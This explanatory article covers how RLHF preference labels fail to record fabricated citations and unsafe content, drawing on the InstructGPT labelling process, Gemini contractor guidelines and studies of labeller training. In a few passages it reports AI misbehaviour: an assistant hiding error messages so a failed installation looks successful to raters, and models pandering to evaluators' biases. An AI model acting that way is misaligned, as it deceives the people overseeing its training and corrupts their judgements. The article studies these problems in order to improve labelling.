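# Finding the fabricated facts and unsafe content that human preference labels miss

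## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In the most common version, a person called a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these preference comparisons and train the model to produce the kind of response that labellers tend to pick. Many papers refer to labellers as raters, annotators or crowdworkers.

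A choice between two responses is easy to collect because judging usually takes less work than writing, but it holds very little information. A labeller who picks response A over response B records only that A seemed better overall. The label does not show whether A was good, or whether it contained an invented court case or a dangerous drug dose.

Failures of that sort are red flags, serious enough that a developer would want them recorded whichever response is better. One kind is fabrication, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, which most of the literature calls hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts both plain errors and wholly invented content as hallucination, and notes that models often state them with great confidence. Invented references are the clearest case. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an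 audit of ten commercial models, describes them as correctly formatted, appropriate to the context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until somebody looks them up.

The other kind is unsafe content, meaning text that could lead a reader into harm or help a reader harm others, such as encouragement of self-harm or working instructions for a weapon. Unsafe content often can't be checked against a source the way a fabrication can, and two careful labellers can disagree about it, since the same paragraph on drug interactions may protect one reader and help another do damage. There is also less evidence on how often labellers miss it, because most studies of missed flaws concern facts.

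### From comparison to trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Once the comparisons have been collected, the reward model scores responses in place of the labellers, and it penalises only the faults it has learned to detect.

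The usual reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each response has a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers alter a language model to output a single number and train it until its scores predict the labels. Training lowers the average over all pairs of the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower.

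Labellers often give more than a bare choice. They may mark A as "much better" or rate each response from 1 to 5. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces rankings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and keeps the ratings separately. The training labels then no longer record how strong each preference was. Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on comparisons therefore favours behaviour that does well in the median case over behaviour that does well on average. If one style of medical answer is slightly clearer than its rival in 95 cases out of 100 and dangerous in the other five, it wins 95 comparisons. A reward model that cannot tell the dangerous cases apart will score that style about three points higher than its rival,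 however grave those five cases are.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process that Lambert calls post-training. Developers also train models on example responses and, in fields such as mathematics, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation, builds on the same Bradley–Terry formula and has the same limitation.

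### Why a shared fabrication leaves no trace

Suppose a user asks whether coffee raises blood pressure. Response A is clear and well organised, while Response B makes the same points but rambles. Both cite the same nonexistent trial in a cardiology journal. The labeller reasonably picks A as the better response.

Suppose that, leaving the citation aside, A deserves 2 points and B deserves 1, and that an ideal reward model would take 5 points off each for the invented source. The ideal scores are then −3 and −4, and the formula gives σ(−3 − (−4)) = σ(1) = 0.73. A reward model that ignores the citation gives scores of 2 and 1, and the formula again gives σ(2 − 1) = σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is about 0.31 for both reward models, so training on this pair does not favour the ideal one. The same holds for a penalty c of any size, because (r_A − c) − (r_B − c) = r_A − r_B.

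More preference labels would not help. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), a mathematical study of RLHF, restates an earlier proof that even a complete set of choice probabilities determines the scores only up to an additive constant. Since labellers compare responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ between prompts. A prompt whose responses all contain equally bad fabrications therefore produces the same kind of labels as one whose responses contain none. This is harmless for most purposes, because training needs only the relative quality of responses, but whether a response contains a fabrication doesn't depend on how it compares with others.

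The reward model can still learn the penalty from other pairs. If only A contained the invented trial and the labeller took the full 5 points off A's score, the difference would be −3 − 1 = −4 and the chance of A winning would fall to about 2%. After training on enough such pairs, the reward model may apply the penalty elsewhere too. So it matters how often both responses in a pair are flawed.

When a labeller compares two responses from the same model, it seems fairly common for both to contain the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, put trivia and science questions to models of several sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Wherever a model answered wrongly, they drew 15 more answers and counted the errors that came back with the same meaning every time. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but errors that repeated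 did not, and sometimes became slightly more frequent.

Taking the two responses from different models should help, but the evidence is mixed on how much. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one Qwen model kept repeating an error, and found that a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Its questions are multiple-choice, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from, so models' errors probably overlap less in free text.

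Two different invented references also cancel out if they deserve the same penalty. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that fabricated a reference generally made up their own and rarely reproduced parts of those already circulating. The five tested models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of responses, though they had no web search and might do better with it. If fabrications occurred independently at that rate, both responses would be fabricated in about one pair in eight. The true share is probably higher, because an obscure topic makes both responses more likely to be fabricated.

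### Three ways a flawed response wins

Often only one of the two responses contains a red flag, and sometimes that response wins. The label doesn't show why. To separate the possible reasons, call the response with the red flag A. Let m be A's lead on everything else, and let w be the effect of the red flag on the labeller's opinion of A. In this simple picture, the labeller leans towards A whenever m + w > 0.

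If the labeller does not notice the flaw, w is zero and A wins on its other merits. The reward model then learns no penalty for the flaw, and more labels from equally inattentive labellers will not change that. Lang and colleagues analyse a version of this problem in which labellers see only part of what a system did, and show that RLHF with unlimited comparisons then favours whatever looks best to the labellers. Their example is a software assistant that hides its error messages, so a failed installation can look successful. A fabricated citation can likewise look real if nobody looks it up. Labellers are more likely to see the flaw if they have more time, access to sources or knowledge of the subject. But knowledge alone may not be enough. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical chatbot responses, reports that even experts needed to do research, and that both major and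 minor errors went unnoticed on a first pass.

A labeller may also see the flaw and decide that A is still the better answer. Here w is negative but m is larger. The reward model still learns a penalty for the flaw, because flawed responses win less often than they otherwise would, but the penalty is only as heavy as the labellers make it. Extra checking time doesn't help when the labeller has already found the error, so the developer has to change how much weight labellers give it or change the question they answer. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did both when they asked specialists in Islamic thought to compare model responses. Their instructions put factual correctness first among six criteria, list fabricated references and invented quotations as critical errors that typically outweigh a response's good qualities, and let the assessor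 answer "Both Fail". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar option and allows length, fluency and formatting to count only as tie-breakers.

The "Both Fail" option lets assessors record shared failures, but they can still disagree about what counts as one. In one comparison by Sencar and colleagues, three assessors judged the same 150 pairs. One chose "Both Fail" for 32% of them, the others for 6% and about 5%. A form that offered only A or B would have recorded all of those verdicts as wins. To build its training data, the team paired responses that the experts had judged unacceptable with responses that the experts had written or corrected. The flaw is then in only one response of each pair, so the difference in scores can reflect it.

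Labellers who like the flaw cause the most trouble. A false claim may confirm what they already believe, or reckless advice may match their view of what adults should be free to try. Then w is positive, A can win even when it is otherwise the worse response, and the reward model learns to reward the flaw. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and harmful opinions among the causes of bad labels. They also warn that trained models can pander to evaluators' biases, although they think it is unclear how much RLHF causes this. More reading time will not help if labellers have read the passage and approve of it, and an instruction to put correctness first will not help if they believe the false claim. The remedy is to choose labellers carefully and give them a standard outside their own opinions, such as a written policy or a source they must consult.

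Some cases fit more than one category. For example, a labeller who mistakes an invented citation for a real one has missed the fabrication and may also be impressed by how well sourced the answer looks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the related case of a labeller who rewards a wrong answer for sounding confident.

A preference label doesn't show whether an annotator missed an error or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers and added one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, to one answer in each pair. They tried to keep its style the same. Three annotators then compared the answers. Excluding ties, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average, so nearly a quarter of their choices favored the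 answer with the added errors.

### Agreement and accuracy

To find out how often labellers miss red flags, a developer has to ask them about each response separately and compare their replies with a reference label, the answer that everyone treats as correct. Many papers call this a gold label. The following table uses invented numbers for 1,000 responses, of which 50 contain a fabrication according to the reference labels. Two equally skilled labellers read all the responses independently.

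| | Fabrication present (50) | No fabrication (950) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each labeller flags | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Each labeller passes | 30 | 931 | 961 |
| Each labeller's error rate | 60% (miss rate) | 2% (false-alarm rate) | 4.9% |
| Both give the same answer (expected) | 26 | 913 | 939 |

The miss rate is the share of responses with a red flag that a labeller passes, here 30 out of 50. The false-alarm rate is the share of responses without a red flag that the labeller flags, here 19 out of 950. Agreement is how often the two labellers give the same answer. Both flag 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the fabrications and both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they agree on about 26 of the 50. They also agree on about 913 of the other 950, which makes overall agreement roughly 94%. Yet each labeller misses 60% of the fabrications, and both are wrong on 18 of the 26 fabrications they agree on.

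The 94% is high mainly because fabrications are rare in this example. A labeller who flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time, and two such labellers would agree on everything. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged 3.9% of responses at random would agree about 92.5% of the time, so kappa here is only about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a better warning sign than the raw percentage, but it still measures agreement, so if both labellers had flagged the same 39 responses, kappa would be 1 and the miss rate would still be 60%.

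The table also assumes that the labellers err independently. In that case, if a developer counted a response as flagged when either labeller flagged it, the pair would catch 32 of the 50 fabrications and raise about 38 false alarms. If both labellers caught the same 20, the second would add nothing. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, and people who share instructions and misconceptions probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Language models can make correlated mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

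Published agreement rates for preference comparisons are lower than those in the table. Casper and colleagues cite rates from 63% to 77% in three early projects. These rates measure agreement about which response people preferred, and some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. The rates therefore can't establish whether labellers missed fabrications.

Miss rates can be wrong because the reference labels can miss errors too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used one annotator's labels for 900 answers as the human reference, and a second annotator's labels only to estimate reliability. The annotators worked from reference answers and could consult outside sources where those did not settle a claim. But a reference annotator can still pass a fabrication, and a labeller who catches it is then scored as raising a false alarm. In *Beyond Majority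 Vote*, comments about possible errors frequently led the adjudicator to mark an error after the expert's first reading. The errors that escape a first reading are likely to be the hard ones, so a miss rate calculated without them will tend to be too low.

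## How labellers are chosen and instructed: InstructGPT and Gemini

How much fabricated or unsafe content a labeller misses depends partly on decisions the developer makes beforehand, such as whom to hire, what to teach them and what to ask. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes these decisions for InstructGPT. It came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and the team had only about 40 contractors. The paper is dated but still useful because it gives both the hiring tests and the wording of the instructions.

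### Hiring the InstructGPT labellers

OpenAI recruited its contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at identifying potentially harmful responses, so it gave candidates a four-part screening.

Candidates first marked which prompts and responses in a test set were sensitive, and OpenAI's researchers measured how often these labels agreed with their own. Sensitive text meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text. Next, candidates ranked several responses to real user prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to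 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it hoped this self-assessment would help it choose a team whose members together covered many areas.

OpenAI's rough cut-offs for choosing labellers were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on ranking and an average score of 6 out of 7 for written answers. It made the final choice subjectively.

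The flagging test came closest to a test for red flags, but if only 20% of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would still pass. Sensitive content, which provokes strong feelings, is also different from unsafe content. A harmless political joke might provoke strong feelings, but a calm paragraph that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller would not. The screening did not specifically test whether candidates could find false statements, although the ranking test may have favoured people who noticed them.

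OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to see whether other people shared the first group's preferences. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and the screened ones 72.6%, so there is no sign that screening made preferences more consistent. Screening may still have selected people who notice more sensitive content, but OpenAI did not report what share of it either group missed.

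### Training and feedback

New labellers on the InstructGPT project went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI had developed this approach in an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach step by step.

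They were trying to fix a problem with an even earlier project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI checked its freelancers by mixing test questions into their ordinary work. Even so, an author and a labeller picked the same best summary of a Reddit post only 38% of the time. Labellers chose among several summaries, so this figure isn't comparable with agreement rates for pairs. Still, the resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

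Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements with them and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. Each new labeller completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labelling website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

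In the main task, labellers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This brought out ambiguities that they might have overlooked after reading the post. It is probably less useful for finding fabrications, because a summary can state an invented detail clearly and the labeller has not yet compared it with the post. The labellers then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

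The researchers checked labellers' work throughout the project. They drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could calculate agreement and show labellers where they had differed from others. They also held office hours, occasionally arranged video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. OpenAI added another check in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second labeller often gave detailed feedback on the first labeller's work and the first could reply.

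After this process, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have revealed flaws that one of them had missed, or it may simply have led them to adopt the same view.

Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. OpenAI did the same for most InstructGPT comparisons to save money.

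The summarisation project's instructions also treated accuracy differently depending on the question labellers were asked. When they compared summaries, accuracy came third in a list of six qualities, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. The rule was much stricter when they rated a single summary for accuracy from 1 to 7. Any statement the post did not support, however small, limited the score to 5, and a substantial one lowered it to about 4.

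One comparison that the researchers picked out as difficult illustrates the gap. A woman had posted about her anxiety before shopping for a wedding dress. Summary A said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not explicitly said. Summary B was accurate but left out most of her problem. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. An accuracy rating for each summary would have helped show whether those four had missed the error or thought it minor.

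### Which criterion came first

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response does what the user intended, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. For example, a summary must not add details that the source lacks, and an answer to a question with a false premise should correct the premise. A harmless response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. It also doesn't give bad real-world advice.

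These aims can conflict. When labellers produced the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation of the trained models, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

OpenAI gave a practical reason for the difference. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and the company had not yet worked out which ones. Different applications carry different risks, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. This explains the low priority of harmlessness better than the low priority of truthfulness, since a model can often answer without inventing a source. But truthfulness can also reduce helpfulness. An honest "I don't know" helps the user less than a correct answer does, and a labeller who doesn't check may think it less helpful than an invented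 answer.

The reward model learned from the training labels, and the instructions for those labels allowed a labeller to pick a response for its helpfulness even after noticing an invented source. The stricter evaluation came after the reward model had been trained, so it could only measure the result.

Even the evaluation instructions let labellers rank a slightly less truthful or harmless response higher if it was much more helpful and the task was outside high-stakes fields such as medicine, law, therapy and loan applications. If two responses were about equally helpful but had different faults, labellers had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user. If the task did not make that clear, they recorded a tie.

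Suppose that only the clearer answer to the earlier question about coffee and blood pressure cites a nonexistent trial. The labeller should then prefer the rambling answer, because the exception doesn't apply to medical questions. But they will only know to do this if they discover that the trial doesn't exist. The excerpt that OpenAI published from its instructions asks for accurate information but does not tell labellers to look claims up. It did generally tell them to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise.

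Instructions can also have side effects. OpenAI told labellers to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), and InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. For example, when a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected the instruction was partly to blame.

### Flags beside the ranking

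Before ranking the responses to a prompt, labellers looked at each one separately. They gave it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions. OpenAI changed the questions during the project, but the paper lists these eleven:

| Subject | Yes/no items |
|---|---|
| Doing the task | Fails to follow the correct instruction or task; satisfies a constraint in the instruction; inappropriate for a customer assistant |
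| Facts | Hallucination |
| Harm | Sexual content; violent content; encourages or fails to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm; denigrates a protected class; gives harmful advice |
| Opinion | Expresses an opinion; expresses a moral judgement |

Flags like these can record a fabrication that both responses share. But OpenAI trained its reward model on the rankings alone and used the flags to evaluate its models. If a labeller flagged a response for hallucination but ranked it first for its helpfulness, the reward model would still be trained to score it highest.

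The ranking method also multiplied mistakes. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into every possible pair. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36, and each response appears in eight of them. If the labeller overlooked a fabrication in one response, the mistake affected all eight of its pairs, and usually no second labeller ranked the same responses and could catch it.

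The paper's main figure on fabrication comes from the hallucination flag. Labellers used this flag for closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where the response should contain only information from the user's text. They flagged invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses to these tasks and 41% of those from GPT-3, the model InstructGPT is based on. Only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, and the figure leaves out open questions, where a model can invent a court case or a medical trial and the labeller has no source text to check it against.

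Both percentages also depend on what the labellers noticed. If they missed 30% of the fabrications in each model's responses and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 30% for InstructGPT and about 59% for GPT-3, so InstructGPT's rate would still be about half of GPT-3's. But if InstructGPT's fabrications were harder to spot than GPT-3's, the real improvement would be smaller than OpenAI measured.

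Unsafe content was harder to define. Early in the project, labellers also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic sentences, for example, could do harm in a chatbot but be useful for training a program that detects toxicity. The more specific questions about violence, abuse or sexual content needed less guesswork, but most of those problems were too rare in the test data to show a statistically significant difference between models. The paper therefore offers much less evidence on unsafe advice than on fabrication.

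Rating responses one at a time can also change a labeller's verdict. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses, both by rating each response separately and by choosing between the two. The annotators had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". Each annotator's separate ratings, converted into a preference, matched that annotator's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third possible answer. Many of the mismatches involved "no preference", and only about 12% were outright reversals. The study had no reference labels for factual errors, so it can't show which format catches more of them, but it suggests that a developer can't simply work out one kind of judgement from the other.

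### The contracted raters of Google's Gemini

Press reports give a less complete picture of more recent work. Google uses contractors from GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, to assess answers from its Gemini models. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch, citing internal documents, reported a change to the contractors' guidelines.

Gemini raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise for it, for instance in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question that reached somebody without a scientific background. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood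 and add a note saying the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to pass the question to someone better qualified. Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only judging the parts they understood.

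If Google's description is right, these ratings differ from the labels that trained InstructGPT's reward model, and a missed error would not directly affect what Gemini learns. It could still make Gemini look more accurate than it is, depending largely on what Google does with the raters' notes. Suppose a cardiology answer cites a fabricated trial, and a rater without medical training approves the layout but notes that they can't judge the medicine. If Google treats the facts as unchecked, the rating does no harm and the feedback on layout may be useful. But if Google counts the rating as a pass, its statistics will include the answer as correct despite the fabricated trial. Google did not say in its reply to Engadget how it treats such ratings.

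Even qualified raters need time to check a claim, so time pressure is a separate problem. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which drew on a Bloomberg report, describes contractors who had only minutes for some answers when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. The guidelines sometimes told them to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and added: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked them to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A quick search can confirm the usual dose, but it is less likely to settle whether that dose is safe for a user who has also mentioned kidney disease.

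Similar complaints continued after the name changed. Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers described disheartening conditions to The Christian Science Monitor in 2024. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, summarising a 2025 Guardian report, says many raters faced tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. GlobalLogic declined to comment for a 2025 article in The Nation on AI training work.

Raters with less time and expertise probably miss more errors, at least in claims that need research. But none of these reports compared the ratings with reference labels, so they don't show how many errors raters missed. They rely on internal documents and on workers who chose to talk to journalists. To measure the effect of the new skipping rule, Google would have to give similar raters the same answers under the old and new rules and count the errors they missed. It would also have to count the prompts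 that raters skipped under the old rule, because fabrications in unrated answers go unrecorded too.

### Written guidelines after InstructGPT

Mercor, a company that supplies labellers to AI developers, has published an undated sample of instructions for preference work, titled *Example RLHF guidelines*. Under these guidelines, labellers write prompts in their own area of expertise and rank the responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. They must also explain the ranking in writing and mention any trade-offs. The sample is useful for comparison with the other instructions, but it is not evidence of how well labellers perform.

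| Guidelines | What comes first | Where a fabrication in both responses can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The essence of the post, then clarity, then accuracy | In a separate accuracy rating |
| InstructGPT, training labels | Helpfulness | In the yes/no flags |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with exceptions | In the yes/no flags |
| Mercor | Helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness | In the written explanation |
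| Sencar and colleagues | Factual correctness | In the verdict "Both Fail" |

Mercor's order of priorities resembles the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data, so it also lets a labeller prefer a helpful response with an invented source. The written explanation may mention the invented source, but someone has to read the explanation and turn it into a separate label before a reward model can learn from it. A yes/no flag takes less work to use, but it can't record an error that the form doesn't ask about.

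Published research often leaves out such details. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long generated texts. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with each other, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

The news site 404 Media has made public some of OpenAI's more recent internal rules. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarised 404 Media's reporting in September 2026, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. In one project, contractors score replies from real ChatGPT conversations, including for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). The rules forbid contractors to use AI for their ratings. Other contractors check the work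 for signs of AI use, such as repetitive phrasing or unusually fast answers, but they may not use AI detection tools, which the guidelines describe as unreliable.

The ban makes sense if the aim is to collect human judgements, since a contractor who copies a chatbot's verdict also copies its mistakes. But these rules mainly concern whether a person did the work, so a contractor can follow all of them and still overlook an invented citation.

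Some contractors may not be trying to find errors. One anonymous contractor who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response. This is a single account, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is.

If labellers made even a modest share of their choices at random, the reward model would learn a weaker penalty for a serious flaw. In the earlier example, an invented trial cut a response's chance of winning from 73% to about 2%. If one choice in ten were random, those figures would become about 71% and 7%, and a reward model that fitted them exactly would learn a penalty of about 3.5 points instead of 5.

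## Whether training helps labellers find errors

OpenAI screened the InstructGPT labellers and gave them detailed instructions, but it did not show that either step helped them notice more errors. To show that, researchers would have to train only some labellers, then give both groups responses with known errors. A limited search for such trials from 2025 and 2026 found none on fabrications, and it did not cover unsafe content. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, such as recognising machine-written text, marking mistakes in translations and grading medical answers.

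### Short lessons for untrained labellers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether people could tell if a person or a language model had written a passage. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read five passages of one type (stories, local news or recipes), each a little over 100 words long, and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The researchers then grouped the ratings into human or machine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

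Untrained participants were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it came from the larger GPT-3. In a sample of 150 of their comments, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. This focus on form may explain the lower accuracy with GPT-3, which already wrote so fluently that form was little help. Some participants gave the same feature, such as formality, as a reason for opposite verdicts.

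The researchers then repeated the GPT-3 task with new participants and put one of three short lessons at the start.

| Lesson | What participants received | Pay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the task | $1.25 | 50% |
| Instructions | Advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and a warning that grammar, spelling and style can mislead | $1.25 | 52% |
| Examples | Three practice passages, with the answer and an explanation after each guess | $1.75 | 55% |
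| Comparison | The same three passages, each next to one from the opposite source | $2.25 | 53% |

Only the examples raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and only when the researchers pooled all three kinds of text. Accuracy rose from 48% to 57% on stories and from 50% to 56% on recipes, but only from 51% to 53% on news, which is probably the closest of the three to the factual answers that labellers check.

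Some of the improvement may also have come from participants becoming more suspicious. After the examples, they judged fewer passages to be human, so they caught more of the machine-written ones. On news, they caught 45% instead of 37%, but the share of their "machine" verdicts that were correct fell from 54% to 52%. Similarly, a lesson about fabrications could lead labellers to miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms. The examples also made participants more confident. They chose a "definitely" option about 65% of the time, up from about 50%, although their accuracy rose by only five percentage points.

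Recognising machine text is a different task from finding errors, since a model can write an accurate news report and a person can write a false one. The more relevant result for labelling may be that the share of reasons participants gave that were about content doubled to 50% after the examples. Labellers who pay attention to content are more likely to notice a claim that seems wrong, but Clark and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed false claims.

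Feedback throughout the task may work better than a lesson at the start. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages each. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other. Participants randomly assigned to a feedback group learned the right answer after every pair, while the rest saw only their overall results at the end. The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. The feedback group also improved during the session, although nobody explained what to look for.

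Feedback also seems to have corrected some false assumptions. Participants tended to think that a human had written the passage they found easier to read. Without feedback, their odds of being right were about eight times higher when this was true than when it was false, but with feedback they were only about three times higher. Participants without feedback did worse than chance on the answers they were most confident about.

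A developer could give labellers this kind of feedback only on responses whose errors it already knew. The feedback might also help less with fabrications, because an invented reference can look exactly like a real one, while people can learn from enough examples what GPT-4o's Czech tends to look like.

Some researchers have trained labellers to recognise fabrications but have not compared them with an untrained group. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a dataset in English, Arabic and Turkish, two native speakers of each language attended a 45-minute training session and received written guidelines with examples. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) used similar training and reports an average kappa of 0.83. These values are high, but the task was easier than ordinary labelling because the labellers saw each original text next to an edited version that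 might contain a fabrication, and only had to examine the differences.

### Marking each error in a translation

Instead of training beginners, a developer can hire people who already have the relevant skill, and can ask them to mark each error rather than give an overall rating. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) did both in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They used news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, with ten sets from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest.

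The researchers adapted a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A translator reads a segment, usually a sentence or two, next to the source text and highlights each error. The translator gives each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and one of three severities. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, often because it changes the meaning. A minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.

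Each major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, each minor error adds 1 (or 0.1 for punctuation), and neutral marks add nothing. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. Scores run from 0 for a perfect segment to 25 for the worst.

Suppose a German leaflet says "Nehmen Sie die Tablette zweimal täglich vor dem Essen ein" ("Take the tablet twice a day before meals"). A system translates it as "Take the tablet twice a week before the meals", without a full stop.

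| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "week" instead of "day" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Unnecessary "the" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

Three translators mark the errors in each segment, and the final score is the average of their penalties. If one of them overlooks "week", the three penalties are 6.1, 6.1 and 1.1, and the average is about 4.4. The individual marks still show what the third translator missed. The marks also show errors that two systems share, because if both wrote "week", each translation would get a 5-point penalty.

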